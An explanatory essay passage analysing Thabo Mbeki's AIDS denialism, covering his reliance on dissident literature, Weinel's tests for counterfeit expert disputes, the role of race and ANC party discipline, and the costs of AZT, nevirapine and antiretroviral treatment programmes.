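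Brink also wrote a manuscript, *Debating AZT*, which he says in *Martin Weinel's critique of Mbeki* moved Mbeki to investigate the drug. It consisted mainly of quotations from scientific papers about AZT's toxicity, with Brink's sarcastic comments. Brink told Weinel that he had written only about the risks. His selection could mislead even when each quotation was accurate. For example, he quoted researchers' concern in a 1997 paper that high doses of AZT might raise children's risk of cancer later in life, but left out their next sentence, in which they judged that the need to prevent a potentially fatal infection "should outweigh the potential cancer risk".

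By August 1999 Mbeki also had a collection of papers by Duesberg. According to a scientist whom Weinel interviewed, Mbeki asked a small group at the Medical University of South Africa for advice. They tried to explain the evidence, the remaining uncertainty and why doctors had to act before they knew everything. The contact was brief, and Mbeki stayed in touch only with those who agreed that AZT was too toxic to use. Weinel's informants are anonymous, but a second person who knew about the meeting confirmed that it ended quickly because the advice was unwelcome. If they are right, Mbeki had heard the mainstream view at least once before he spoke to parliament.

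A few days before the speech, somebody sent Mbeki a long review of AZT by the Perth Group. It argued that the body cannot convert AZT into the form that acts on HIV, and that the drug therefore harms patients without affecting the virus. Myburgh suspects this paper prompted Mbeki to go public.

### Why reading was not enough

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "primary source knowledge" for what people learn by reading scientific papers without any contact with the scientists who write them. Weinel concludes that Mbeki had, at best, knowledge of this kind. Such knowledge can sound impressive. When Mbeki discussed whether the body adds phosphate to AZT on a visit to the United States in May 2000, a *Washington Post* reporter praised his command of science. But he was repeating the Perth Group's central claim, and could not check it. The claim relied partly on a 1986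 laboratory experiment. David Back, a toxicologist who gave evidence for AZT's manufacturer, said that the experiment was never meant to reproduce conditions in the body. Understanding the technical terms is not enough to judge whether Back or the Perth Group was right.

People who only read the literature also can't tell which papers matter, because much of what scientists think of one another's work is never published. Collins found an example among physicists searching for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. In 1992 Joseph Weber urged members of the US Congress not to fund laser detectors costing hundreds of millions of dollars, arguing that his much cheaper metal bars were just as sensitive. He could point to at least two published papers, while his opponents had a refutation that had only just come out. Physicists had rejected Weber's claims at conferences throughout the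 1980s but had not published their reasons, because no decision depended on them until he approached Congress. Anyone who judged by the journals would therefore have seen an even contest.

Mbeki made a similar mistake about the Perth Group's review. He praised it as a very long article with "millions of references" in a "very senior scientific journal". Mike Cherry, a zoologist who wrote for *Nature*, noticed that it reported no new experiments. A database search found 6,472 articles on AZT, but the review omitted almost everything from the previous five years, when doctors had begun using the drug to protect babies. Cherry had never heard of the journal. Nattrass later found that other journals had cited it 1,148 times in 2004, compared with 159,498 times for the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

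Cherry had written scientific reviews himself, so he could tell that this one was poor. Because he had no special knowledge of AZT, he asked a pharmacologist and a virologist to assess the chemistry. They pointed to two recent studies, both missing from the review, in which AZT alone had reduced the amount of virus in patients.

Importance is as hard to judge as quality. In 1999 French researchers reported that eight children among 1,754 mother-and-child pairs had a disorder of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, after exposure to AZT or similar drugs. Mbeki compared the finding to thalidomide, the sedative that crippled thousands of unborn children around 1960. The French researchers themselves recommended that doctors continue to give AZT. Simple arithmetic helps to explain why:

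harm: 8 ÷ 1,754 = about 4.6 cases per 1,000 births

benefit: 25.5% − 8.3% = 17.2 percentage points, or 172 infections prevented per 1,000 births

The benefit figure comes from the 1994 trial of AZT in pregnancy. Even if the drugs had caused all eight cases, AZT would have prevented about 38 infections for each case. A South African specialist told Weinel that other research groups had then checked their own records and found nothing close to the French rate.

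Weinel points out that if Mbeki had relied on textbooks instead of papers from the internet, he might have agreed with the specialists. But he would have had no better way of knowing whether he had picked the right books.

### Weinel's four tests

Goldman's five sources of evidence are meant to help a novice decide which expert to believe. Weinel takes on the easier task of deciding whether experts really disagree at all. He imagines waking up convinced that kiwi fruit cause lung cancer and starting a national panic with a press release. No government could investigate every such claim. He therefore proposes four tests, and says that a dispute that fails any of them is counterfeit and should not affect policy.

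**Continuity with science.** A claim may contradict accepted science, but its supporters must intend it to fit with the rest of what scientists know. The claim that AZT does more harm than good meets this criterion because it is an ordinary claim about a drug. The criterion excludes a book chapter that reached the health ministry in 2000, in which William Cooper claimed that aliens, the CIA and a secret society called the Illuminati had created HIV to reduce the world's population. Tshabalala-Msimang sent copies of the chapter to every provincial health department.

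**Expertise of the originator.** The person who starts the dispute must have relevant expertise, gained through contact with specialists or long practical experience. Weinel says the AZT dispute fails this test because Mbeki started it and had neither. That depends on who counts as the originator, and Mbeki insisted he was only reporting what researchers had said. If Duesberg started the dispute, the originator was a distinguished expert on retroviruses, though Karetnikov says he had never worked on HIV. Weinel replies that Mbeki was not acting as a reporter, because specialists were not having the argument he described. This is a fair answer, but it relies more on the state of opinion among specialists than on Mbeki's lack of expertise.

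**Research behind the claim.** Somebody must have done experiments, made systematic observations or worked out a theory that supports the claim. Weinel's example of a claim that fails this test is the one behind the British MMR vaccine scare. The AZT dispute is harder to classify. Plenty of research showed that AZT could be toxic, but ministers had to decide whether its risks to mothers and babies outweighed its benefits. Weinel found that none of the papers Brink used against giving AZT to pregnant women concluded that the risks were greater. The Perth Group did conclude this, by reinterpreting other people's results.

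**Specialists must still be debating the claim.** Weinel searched the literature and found only one peer-reviewed paper concluding that AZT's risks outweighed its benefits, a review by the Perth Group. There were hundreds of papers on the other side. He dates the review to November 1999, after Mbeki's speech, while Brink dates it to June. Mbeki apparently had an advance copy in October, so the date matters more for what other readers could have known than for what he knew.

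The hundreds of studies included four placebo-controlled trials of AZT for preventing transmission to babies. In these trials, the only side effect more common among babies exposed to the drug was the temporary anaemia that the 1994 trial had reported. Another team followed 234 uninfected children from the 1994 trial for up to 5.6 years and found no harm. On 4 October 1999, just over three weeks before Mbeki's speech, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to discuss recent developments, including safety. Weinel found no disagreement in the transcript about whether AZT's benefits justified its use. The advisers said that nobody could yet know the effects after 20 or 30 years, but did not treat this as a reason to withhold the drug.

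The dispute's failure on this last test is the strongest evidence that it was counterfeit, regardless of who started the argument. Weinel puts this test first in his thesis. But applying it requires a survey of the whole field, which a president cannot do alone. Mbeki could have asked the Medicines Control Council, whose job included this. Whether the council reported for or against his government, he would at least have known what the specialists thought.

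### How equal seats produced a draw

Dissidents held about half the seats on Mbeki's 2000 advisory panel. A leading South African scientist told Weinel that the 16 or so on the panel were practically all the dissidents that existed. The other members were a small sample of mainstream scientists worldwide.

A rough calculation shows how far this was from proportional. The Durban Declaration had about 5,000 signatories. If there were 16 dissidents for every 5,000 people who accepted that HIV causes AIDS, a panel of 33 chosen in proportion would have included:

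33 × 16 ÷ 5,016 = about 0.1 dissidents

Even if the scientist had missed nine dissidents out of ten, their fair share would have been a single seat.

The panel's even split reflected only whom the government had invited. But outsiders usually treat an expert panel as a sample of expert opinion, so when they see 16 people on each side, they reasonably conclude that the question is open. A deadlock was likely before the panel met in Pretoria, because the dissidents had spent years rejecting the evidence that the other members would present.

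Mainstream scientists had no good way to respond to such an invitation to debate. Taking part helped to make the contest look equal, but refusing made them seem afraid to defend their views. Smith lists the idea that debate settles scientific questions among the common tropes of science denial. He gives an example from Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s 2021 book *The Real Anthony Fauci*, which criticises the AIDS researcher John Moore for refusing to debate a dissident. Moore had explained that a public forum would give his opponent "a credibility that he does not merit".

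Equal representation makes sense when specialists really are divided. Weinel mentions that experts disagreed about the risk of genetically modified crops cross-fertilising with other plants. A panel with equal numbers from each side would have given ministers a fair picture of that dispute.

### Could the tests silence someone who is right?

Brink published a long reply to Weinel. Many of its medical claims are wrong, including the claim that AZT and nevirapine do not protect babies from HIV, which randomised trials had disproved. But two of its arguments do not depend on whether he was right about AZT.

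One argument in Mbeki's defence is that he never claimed to have settled the matter. His speech reported what others had alleged and called for an investigation. Weinel partly agrees. He does not think it was wrong in itself for Mbeki to have doubts in October 1999, but thinks he should have consulted the council before going public. Weinel finds it illegitimate that Mbeki went on doubting after February 2000, when the council had reported and answered his question. Brink calls the council's reports "disgraceful", which suggests that no favourable finding would have satisfied Brink.

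Brink's other argument is about conformity. He says AIDS specialists owed their careers to the accepted view, so a president who spent time at their conferences would have absorbed their prejudices along with their knowledge. He quotes Galileo's remark that reasoning is like racing, in which "a single Barbary steed can outrun a hundred dray horses". He also names doctors who were later proved right, among them Widukind Lenz and William McBride, who warned that thalidomide was causing birth defects, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who told nineteenth-century doctors to disinfect their hands before delivering babies.

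Under Weinel's tests, a government in 1961 would have had to take Lenz's and McBride's warnings about thalidomide seriously. Their claim that a drug taken in pregnancy could damage a fetus fitted with the rest of medicine. Lenz was a paediatrician and McBride an obstetrician, so both had relevant expertise. They also had observations to support the claim, since Lenz had questioned the mothers of affected babies and McBride had delivered some of the babies himself. The warnings were new, and specialists had not already examined and rejected the claim. The German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide within weeks of hearing from Lenz.

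Semmelweis is a much harder case. He was an obstetrician, and deaths among mothers in his Vienna ward fell sharply after he made staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution in 1847. He had the expertise and the evidence, but many leading doctors rejected his explanation. If they had stopped discussing it, his claim would have failed the test of live argument even though he was right. The test measures what specialists are paying attention to, and they sometimes ignore things they should not. So Brink is right that such tests could silence a correct minority.

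Weinel's tests apply only to policy, so scientists remain free to investigate a claim that governments ignore. He accepts that the claim behind a counterfeit dispute may later prove true. A closed question can also reopen when someone produces new evidence or a better reading of old evidence. But these safeguards would not have helped the women who died while doctors ignored Semmelweis.

A better way to distinguish Semmelweis's case from Mbeki's is to compare the harm that would follow if the dissenters were wrong. A hospital that tried handwashing for a few months would have lost very little if Semmelweis was mistaken, and its own records would have shown whether deaths fell. A government could therefore have acted on his advice without deciding whether his theory was correct. But if the AIDS dissidents were mistaken, thousands of babies would catch a fatal virus while the government withheld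 AZT and scientists argued. Researchers had also already tested AZT in the 1994 trial, much as a hospital could have tested handwashing.

People can also easily overestimate how often dissenters are right, because they remember those who were vindicated, like Semmelweis, and forget the many who were as confident and isolated but mistaken. A government therefore cannot use a list of famous dissenters to judge how likely the next one is to be correct.

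### Whom did Mbeki consult, and when?

Mbeki read the dissidents' work before he met them. Weinel found no evidence that Mbeki spoke to any of them in person before his speech of 28 October 1999, and Myburgh believes that most of Mbeki's wide reading on AZT and the cause of AIDS also came after the speech. In early November he probably met Anita Allen, a journalist who had sent him a dossier on AIDS. In January 2000 he contacted David Rasnick, an American ally of Duesberg, and reportedly telephoned Rasnick and Duesberg to invite them onto his panel. That month he also sent about 1,500 pages of documents to Malegapuru Makgoba of the Medical Research Council, who called them "pure rubbish".

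His early reading probably did shape his opinion, so he wasn't just using the dissidents to justify a view he already held. But he committed himself in public before he had questioned any of them, and his brief contact with local specialists who disagreed had already ended. By the time he sought out dissidents, changing his mind would have been embarrassing. Nobody outside his circle can know whether he was still looking for the truth or only for support, and Weinel declines to guess.

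For other governments, a useful check is therefore to compare when a leader first took a public position with when the leader met dissenters and mainstream specialists. A leader who hears both sides first, and stays in touch with the specialists who disagree, may still make a mistake but has a chance of discovering it. Dissenters who arrive only after the announcement are more likely to be there to defend the leader's position.

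## What part did political identity play?

The dissidents gave Mbeki arguments about AZT and HIV. From 2000 onwards, he also defended his position by appealing to the history of colonialism and apartheid, which mattered far more to most of his listeners than the drug's chemistry.

### Why the science could sound like an insult

Specialists said that HIV in southern Africa was spreading extraordinarily fast, mainly through sex between men and women. *The politics of AIDS in South Africa* (Fassin and Schneider, 2003) reports that surveys found the virus in 0.7 percent of pregnant South African women in 1990 and 24.5 percent in 2000. White rulers had long described black South Africans as promiscuous and diseased, and some people mistook the statistics for the same accusation.

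The accusation was much older than AIDS. The historian Mandisa Mbali (2002) explains in *Mbeki's Denialism and The Ghosts of Apartheid and Colonialism* that colonial doctors who ran campaigns against syphilis often described African sexuality as primitive and uncontrolled. In the 1980s some AIDS researchers speculated, on flimsy evidence, that Africans had caught the virus from monkeys through bizarre sexual practices. Landlords in Europe and America turned away Africans and Haitians as likely carriers. Richard and Rosalind Chirimuuta attacked this prejudice in a 1987 book, *AIDS, Africa and Racism*, and Mbali thinks some of their criticism was fair. However, they also questioned whether HIV caused AIDS and whether the drugs were safe, so their readers encountered justified criticism alongside a false medical claim.

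South African governments had used disease against black people. When plague struck Cape Town in the early 1900s, officials used it to justify moving Africans out of their homes and into the first "native locations" under the Public Health Act. In 1987 the apartheid government introduced a 14-day quarantine for anyone suspected of having AIDS, which officials could extend indefinitely, according to South African History Online's *A History of Official Government HIV/AIDS Policy in South Africa*. In 1992 a member of the white-dominated parliament publicly welcomed the possibility that AIDS would eliminate black people.

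Fassin and Schneider report that in the last years of apartheid, government laboratories were secretly developing chemical and biological weapons, including anthrax intended for black leaders, and looking for ways to sterilise the African population. There were also allegations, though less certain, that the state had tried to spread HIV through infected prostitutes. Because some government scientists had plotted against black people within the previous decade, South Africans had grounds for a fear of such plots that might have seemed deluded elsewhere.

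This history gave black South Africans a good reason to ask who had tested AZT and nevirapine. The answer should have reassured them, because the evidence did not come only from drug companies or only from the West.

Mbeki could have accepted that HIV causes AIDS without accepting the insult. Fassin, a French anthropologist, and Schneider, a health policy researcher in Johannesburg, attribute the speed of the epidemic to inequality, migration and sexual violence, all partly legacies of colonialism and apartheid. Since the late nineteenth century, for example, mining companies had recruited black men from the villages and housed them in hostels far from their wives, where commercial sex was routine. In the mining town of Carletonville, HIV was extremely common even among adults who had only ever had one sexual partner. Mbeki could have cited this evidence, blamed apartheid for the epidemic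 and still supplied the drugs.

### What Mbeki wrote and said

Mbeki began his April 2000 letter to world leaders with facts that few specialists would have disputed. In *thabo mbeki's letter* (2000), as the US broadcaster PBS titled its copy, he noted that AIDS in the West was largely confined to gay men and that deaths there were falling, while millions of Africans were dying of a disease that spread between men and women. He concluded that "a simple superimposition of Western experience on African reality" would be absurd. This was a reasonable point about prevention campaigns. But a virus that passes through sex and blood will spread along different routes in different societies, so a different pattern of infection does not imply a different cause.

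Mbeki then turned to apartheid in his letter. Critics had called some of the dissidents "dangerous and discredited" and urged him not to deal with them. He replied that the apartheid authorities had killed, tortured and silenced people whose views they considered dangerous, and that scientists were now asking him to do the same. The comparison doesn't work, because the scientists wanted him to take medical advice from somebody else, and Duesberg remained free to publish. Mbeki half acknowledged the problem, writing that his comments might be "extravagant" and explaining that South Africans had recently had to look at "the very face of tyranny".

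That July, in his *Speech by President Mbeki at the Opening Session* (2000) of the Durban AIDS conference, Mbeki read out a passage from a 1995 World Health Organization report that called extreme poverty the world's biggest killer. He said that after hearing this story, it seemed to him that "we could not blame everything on a single virus". But the passage he read also described the devastating effect of HIV on young people, and the World Health Organization had not offered poverty as an alternative to the virus. Mbeki also told the delegates, most of whom came from other continents, that they would see only the wealthier part of the city, and complained that his critics' message was "do not ask any questions!"

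Mbeki was most explicit about race in a lecture at the University of Fort Hare in October 2001, which never mentioned AIDS by name. The *Address by President Thabo Mbeki at the Inaugural ZK Matthews Memorial Lecture* (2001) quotes the African-American historian Carter Woodson, who wrote in 1933 that American schools taught black people to despise themselves and that medical schools reminded them of "their role as germ carriers". Mbeki then criticised self-appointed leaders who marched with placards, and said they were convinced that Africans were "natural-born, promiscuous carriers of germs". Mark Heywood, the head of the AIDS Law Project, told the *Mail & Guardian* that Mbeki appeared to be describing people who believed that a virus spread mostly by sex caused AIDS.

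Many of the people carrying placards for AIDS treatment were black. In a speech, Mbeki presented them as victims of a racist education, which turned their disagreement into evidence for his view and meant that no black critic's objection could count against it. The psychologist Pumla Gobodo-Madikizela (2001), in *The government's failure to face the facts is its greatest crime*, called the speech the president's "latest conspiracy theory".

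In March 2002 the ANC sent its branches and other structures a 114-page document whose title began *Castro Hlongwane, Caravans, Cats, Geese*. Hlongwane was a 17-year-old thrown out of a holiday resort by its owner, who allegedly said that he had AIDS and would rape other campers. The unnamed writers used the incident to argue that racism drove the mainstream account of AIDS. The *Mail & Guardian*'s *Aids drugs killed Parks, says ANC* (2002) quoted their sarcastic version of what white people supposedly thought: "Yes, we are sex-crazy! Yes, we are diseased!" The writers also claimed that ARVs had killed Parks Mankahlana, Mbeki's spokesman, and Nkosi Johnson, a 12-year-old who campaigned for people with AIDS.

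The writers also listed drug companies, governments, medicines regulators, scientists, the media and voluntary organisations as having a stake in the belief that HIV causes AIDS. Some people on the list did have financial interests. But it included everyone who could have corrected the writers, so a reader who accepted it had nobody left to check their claims with.

The document's authorship is uncertain. Mbali, writing a few weeks later, attributed it to Peter Mokaba, a senior ANC politician, because there was no proof that Mbeki was responsible, though she noticed that the style resembled Mbeki's speeches. Mark Gevisser's later biography links Mbeki to the document's writing and distribution.

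### Three explanations of Mbeki's stance

Fassin and Schneider ask readers to understand the suspicion before condemning it. They distinguish between refusing to believe that something is real and refusing to accept that it should be happening, and they see both kinds of denial in South Africa's response. For South Africans who had just won democracy, an epidemic that would shorten life expectancy by 20 years was hard to take in and morally outrageous. Fassin and Schneider insist that understanding should not become "indulgence of errors", but they believe doctors who dismissed the suspicion as irrational made the argument harder to settle.

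Geffen and Cameron think this approach excuses too much. They trace Mbeki's views to racially charged paranoia, and compare AIDS denial with Holocaust denial because both blame powerful, hostile groups for inventing a falsehood. They also argue that nobody pushed him into AIDS denial. When he took it up, traditional healers had not organised against ARVs, the alternative medicine industry wanted only looser rules for selling its products, and the ANC in exile had mostly favoured science and modernisation. They also criticise a later book by Fassin, quoting the writer Jonny Steinberg, who called its argument "the anthropology of low expectations" because it came close to implying that African nationalists were bound to get AIDS wrong.

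A third explanation starts from the African Renaissance, Mbeki's programme for the continent's economic and cultural renewal. *Discourse and Disease* (Ospina Salcedo, 2004), a master's thesis, draws on the sociologist Deborah Posel to argue that Africans could not define their own identity, as the programme required, while others defined them by disease and uncontrolled sexuality. This helps to explain why Mbeki accepted much of the West's description of Africa as underdeveloped, and supported policies to open the continent to the world economy, but objected far more strongly to Western descriptions of African bodies. *Understanding Thabo Mbeki's AIDS Denialism* (Piare, 2025), another thesis, similarly reads the Durban speech as a demand for African self-reliance.

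The dissidents' theory came from California and Australia, not Africa, which is a difficulty for this explanation. Ospina Salcedo observes that they had no local explanation for the pattern of AIDS in Africa. She concludes that Mbeki had no rival account of the epidemic and was challenging the authority of those who spoke about it. Myburgh offers a more concrete link to African self-reliance, suggesting that Mbeki had invested too much in Virodene as a homegrown cure. Geffen and Cameron think this may have contributed, but point out that he went on opposing proven drugs after Virodene had failed.

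These interpretations overlap more than their tone suggests. Fassin and Schneider explain why a story about racist science could find an audience. Geffen and Cameron ask why a president with access to the best advice in the country chose to believe it, which is a question about responsibility as well as causes. The African Renaissance explains which part of the science offended him. All three interpretations rely heavily on his speeches and writings, which show how he defended his position but can't prove what led him to it.

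### How one man's view became policy

Mbeki's private beliefs became government policy partly because of how the ANC worked. It was the only party with mass support. The apartheid government had forced its leaders into exile for decades, where discipline protected them and members did not criticise leaders openly. Under the party list system, South Africans voted for a party, and its leaders decided which members would sit in parliament, so an MP who contradicted the president risked their career. According to South African History Online, party members also risked being called unpatriotic or counter-revolutionary, and Mbeki personally coordinated the groups that planned policy.

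Few people in the ANC risked speaking out on AIDS. Geffen and Cameron name Pregs Govender and Barbara Hogan as the only ANC MPs who did so before Madlala-Routledge became deputy health minister, and say that the party penalised both. Saadiq Kariem, a doctor and the ANC's own health secretary, called the *Castro Hlongwane* document "ludicrous", according to JournAIDS's *Peter Mokaba and the Castro Hlongwane Document*. The party later marginalised him. Mbeki eventually dismissed Madlala-Routledge after she spoke out.

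The meeting that approved the distribution of *Castro Hlongwane* shows how this discipline affected a decision. In March 2002 the ANC's national executive committee met to discuss AIDS because Mandela had called for free ARVs in public hospitals. Members told the *Mail & Guardian* that Mokaba got far more time to speak than his opponents and appeared to have the leadership's endorsement. Surprisingly, Tshabalala-Msimang tried to bring in the party's medical advisers, but the committee would not admit them. It did admit Max Mamase, the acting health minister of the Eastern Cape, an outsider who opposed AIDS drugs. Afterwards the party announced that the government would consider wider use of nevirapine that December, but in the same statement it questioned whether the drug worked.

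Those who complained to the newspaper did so anonymously, so the committee's public position is weak evidence of how many members agreed with Mbeki. Some probably did, since Geffen and Cameron acknowledge that his nationalism appealed to some in the party. They also suggest, more speculatively, that the ANC was vulnerable to a leader's eccentric ideas because it had abandoned much of its socialist ideology after communism collapsed in Eastern Europe.

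The ANC's closest allies, the Congress of South African Trade Unions and the South African Communist Party, never adopted Mbeki's AIDS denialism. The unions publicly supported the TAC even though this risked a quarrel with the government. Both groups' members had fought apartheid alongside the ANC, so they had the same reasons to distrust white officials and foreign companies. One likely reason for the difference is that union leaders owed their positions to their members and not to Mbeki.

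### People with the same history who accepted the science

Many black South Africans who had experienced racism accepted the science, so that experience alone does not explain why others rejected it. Nelson Mandela, who had spent 27 years in prison under apartheid, closed the Durban conference five days after Mbeki opened it. He said that "history will judge us harshly" if people did not put aside their differences to save lives, according to *Nelson Mandela calls for unity at the XIIIth International AIDS Conference* in the World Health Organization's *Bulletin*. Desmond Tutu and Malegapuru Makgoba also accepted that HIV causes AIDS. Prospect's *Thabo Mbeki's catastrophe* stressed that the charge against the president came from people such as Makgoba and Rhoda Kadalie, a former human rights commissioner, and not from white racists.

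Ordinary people's reactions are a better test of the role of political identity than those of famous people. On the day Mbeki spoke in Durban, about 5,000 people marched through the city to demand AIDS treatment. According to Green Left's *Mbeki's AIDS stance slammed* (2000), the marchers included Communists, trade unionists, traditional healers and Pan-Africanists, some of the groups that might have been expected to favour an "African" alternative.

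The TAC's members also distrusted drug companies, and took the government's side in court when nearly 40 companies tried to block a law to lower medicine prices. But while Mbeki's distrust of the industry led him to doubt its drugs, the TAC campaigned to make them cheaper. Robins, in *'Long Live Zackie, Long Live'*, argues that the activists responded to the country's history with class politics, while others appealed to cultural nationalism. The activists could therefore accuse the companies of exploiting the poor without disputing the drugs' effects.

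South Africa ruled neighbouring Namibia until 1990 and imposed apartheid there, yet by 2005 Namibia was treating a far larger share of its HIV patients than South Africa was. Mbeki already had this history behind him in 1998, when he was still warning the nation about HIV. His identity and his country's past stayed the same over the next year, but he read the dissidents and publicly committed himself to their view.

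So identity probably protected his doubts more than it created them. It gave him a reason to dismiss people who corrected him, and it gave party members a reason to keep quiet. In other disputes, including those over AI, one sign of this is a leader answering a factual claim by naming the people who make it. Asking who is speaking is sensible, but the leader also needs to check the claim with somebody who has no stake in it.

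In September 2001, Mbeki wrote to Tshabalala-Msimang about reports that AIDS deaths were filling the country's cemeteries. In the letter, which Geffen and Cameron quote, he blamed the "prejudices" of the people who said so. His officials could have checked the reports by counting graves, whether or not those people were prejudiced.

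## Was the rejection a way to avoid the cost of treatment?

Identity helps explain why Mbeki dismissed his critics. But a simpler possible explanation for the refusal itself is that the drugs were expensive.

### The decision of October 1998

On 2 October 1998, Dlamini-Zuma and the nine provincial health ministers decided not to give AZT to pregnant women in public hospitals. A committee of ministers chaired by Mbeki endorsed the decision on 27 October. The Department of Health's *Government Continues to Focus on AIDS Prevention* (1998) gave the reasons. The committee accepted that a short course of AZT had halved transmission in Thailand and could cut the South African rate from 34 to 17 percent. But supplying the drug would cost about R80 million and strain "an already limited health budget". Many South African mothers also breastfed, whereas counsellors in Thailand had advised mothers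 not to. The committee promised to review its decision as new information arrived. It did not mention toxicity, which Mbeki raised a year later.

So in 1998 the government accepted the medical evidence and chose to spend the money elsewhere. In *Zuma defends AZT policy*, Dlamini-Zuma told Barrell and Hess (1998) that 100 mothers with HIV would have about 30 infected babies without treatment and about 15 with AZT. With limited money, she said, it might be better to stop women from catching the virus. The decision angered doctors and people with HIV, although Fred Hayward, president of the South African Society of Obstetrics and Gynaecology, agreed that the state should emphasise prevention.

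The price of AZT weakens the cost argument. Glaxo Wellcome had already cut it to under R400 per mother, more than 70 percent below the world average. The government also shelved the pilot projects, which would have shown what the treatment cost in practice. Asked about this, Dlamini-Zuma's spokesman said simply that "the government cannot afford it", according to *Problem Pregnancy* in The Village Voice.

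### The cost of letting babies catch HIV

Weeks after the decision, Nattrass (1998) objected in *We can't not afford AZT* that the government had ignored what babies with HIV cost the state. She reckoned that AZT cost R1,500 per mother and would save 50 babies for every 100 women, or R3,000 per baby. Both figures were too high. The government estimated that AZT would save 17 babies per 100 women, and Glaxo was charging under R400 per mother. At those figures, the drug would cost at most about R2,350 per baby saved (100 × 400 ÷ 17), so her errors roughly cancelled out. Testing and counselling would add to the cost.

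Skordis and Nattrass, in *Paying to Waste Lives*, later did the calculation in full. They assumed that a child with HIV spent about 12 days of its life in a high-care hospital bed, at $128 a day, and received a state grant of R100 a month until it died at between 32 and 60 months old. Each infected child therefore cost the state between $1,919 and $2,371. The programme's cost included counselling and testing pregnant women, whether or not they had HIV. The saving is then:

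net saving = (infections prevented × cost of an infected child) − cost of the programme

For the lowest nevirapine estimate, this gives 19,265 × $1,919 − $7.9 million, or about $29 million a year. The table shows the full ranges if mothers continued to breastfeed.

| | AZT | Nevirapine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of programme per year | $12.6–22 million | $7.9–8.5 million |
| Infections prevented per year | 13,761–31,993 | 19,265–43,520 |
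| Programme cost per infection prevented | $688–916 | $195–410 |
| Net saving to the state per year | $14–54 million | $29–95 million |

The Treasury probably would not have received all of this saving as cash. Urban hospitals were nearly full, so a bed freed by preventing a baby's infection would have gone to another patient. The study also left out the cost of caring for children who escaped the virus but lost their mothers to it. Costa Gazi, health secretary of the opposition Pan Africanist Congress, suggested that the government withheld AZT because it did not know what to do with so many orphans. The health minister called the remark insulting and defamatory, according to Journ-AIDS. But even if the state had saved nothing, the nevirapine programme would have cost only about $8 million a year.

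The calculation in the table also left out infant formula, which officials often cited as a major expense. Nattrass included it in her evidence for the TAC's court case over nevirapine, which Judge Botha of the High Court summarised in *Treatment Action Campaign v Minister of Health* (2001). She found that nevirapine would save the state R179 per pregnancy if mothers breastfed and R341 if the state supplied formula, because formula prevented further infections. The health department's director-general, Ayanda Ntsaluba, conceded that such programmes might be cost-effective, but said that they needed resources in the short term. This was a fair point, since a province has to pay its counsellors this year but saves on hospital care later.

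### The much larger cost of treating adults

Two doses of nevirapine protected a baby, but adults with AIDS need drugs for life. In December 1998 the three-drug combination that later became South Africa's standard treatment cost a private patient R3,419 a month, according to Geffen and Cameron, while 77 percent of households earned less than R4,000 a month. About ten years later, after campaigners had pushed prices down, the same combination cost R211 a month in the private sector, and the state paid R116 for an equivalent one, about a thirtieth of the 1998 price. Ministers could not have known in 1998 that the price would fall so far.

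Butler (2005), in *South Africa's HIV/AIDS Policy, 1994-2004*, bases his defence of the government on these difficulties. He argues that a "mobilization/biomedical" approach, which relied on political leadership, public campaigning and ARVs, competed with a "nationalist/ameliorative" approach, which concentrated on poverty, nutrition, traditional medicine and palliative care. Butler thinks the ameliorative approach prevailed because it suited the country's administration and politics, whereas weak public institutions limited what doctors could do with ARVs. In his view, the ANC made room for supporters of both and remained cautious because it had calculated that a treatment programme would be unequal and unsustainable.

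The nevirapine case shows why a government might have feared the cost of treatment. The Eastern Cape's health department estimated that a full programme for mothers and babies would cost R56.9 million, when its whole AIDS budget was R33 million. The Northern Province needed R71 million and had an AIDS budget of R7 million. In the Northern Cape, a third of clinics had only one professional nurse. Treating adults would have been far harder. Patients near city hospitals would probably have received the drugs first, and if the money had run out, the state would have had to take treatment away from people whose lives depended on it. *A Review of Antiretroviral Costing Models in South Africa* (2003) reports that the first comprehensive costing of a national treatment programme, in 2000, concluded that the country could not afford it.

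### Geffen and Cameron's reply

Geffen and Cameron make five main objections to Butler, and some are much stronger than others.

They accuse Butler of presenting science and superstition as similarly true paradigms. This is partly unfair, because he was explaining why one policy was easier to carry out, which doesn't imply that it was medically right.

They also say that the party marginalised ANC members who spoke out, and that Butler offers no evidence that Mbeki accommodated supporters of ARVs. But Butler's claim was about the ANC, not Mbeki alone, and the cabinet eventually overruled the health minister. Even so, ANC members who supported the drugs had little influence for several years.

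Third, they find it far-fetched that the ANC would choose a policy that was very costly in the long term to save money in the short term, and they see no evidence that anyone tried to do the calculation. The 2000 study shows that somebody did, although this doesn't prove that ministers relied on the result. Their better argument is that a shortage of money may explain why the government refused to buy the drug, but not why it called the drug poison. Tuberculosis, diabetes and cancer were also hard to treat fairly across the country, but the government did not promote pseudoscience about them.

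Butler had also written that calling people irrational or in denial does not adequately explain what they do. Geffen and Cameron reply that by this logic Hitler's determination to exterminate Jews must have been rational. The example shows that irrational beliefs can drive policy, but not that they drove Mbeki's. They also say that Butler confuses ordinary psychological denial with Mbeki's ideology, which was preoccupied with race and conspiracy, and Mbeki's speeches support them on this.

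Some of their smaller points weaken Butler's case more. If the government had preferred to fight AIDS through nutrition and poverty relief, we would expect it to have pursued both energetically. Geffen and Cameron say that under Tshabalala-Msimang the government never widely distributed reliable printed advice about diet and HIV, and that the TAC organised the first large demonstration for a basic income grant. They accept that hospitals were short of staff, but point out that patients with untreated AIDS added to the burden.

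### What the government's own costing found

Geffen alleges in *Mbeki and AIDS* that a study by civil servants eventually found treatment affordable, that the government therefore covered it up, and that the TAC leaked it.

Officials from the health department and the Treasury compared three levels of ARV coverage with the existing programme, which treated AIDS-related infections (Joint Health and Treasury Task Team, 2003). The percentages in the table are the share of new AIDS patients who would receive ARVs in 2008.

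| Coverage | Annual cost in 2010 (billion rand) | Deaths deferred beyond 2010 | Cost per year of life gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ARVs | 6.7 | none | R10,934 |
| 20% | 8.2–9.0 | 293,000 | R7,435 |
| 50% | 10.8–12.9 | 733,000 | R8,061 |
| 100% | 16.9–21.4 | 1,721,000 | R8,825 |

For the three ARV options, the last column gives the cost of each additional year of life. ARVs were therefore better value than the care that the state already provided. Geffen is right that the study undermined the economic case against treatment, but he overstates its conclusion. The task team said a programme was "feasible" only with careful planning, and did not call it affordable. Full coverage would require an additional R10.2–14.7 billion a year by 2010/11, whereas the whole health service spent about R4.4 billion on HIV in 2001/02. The team also warned that treatment would displace other important health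 services if the government underfunded it in the long term.

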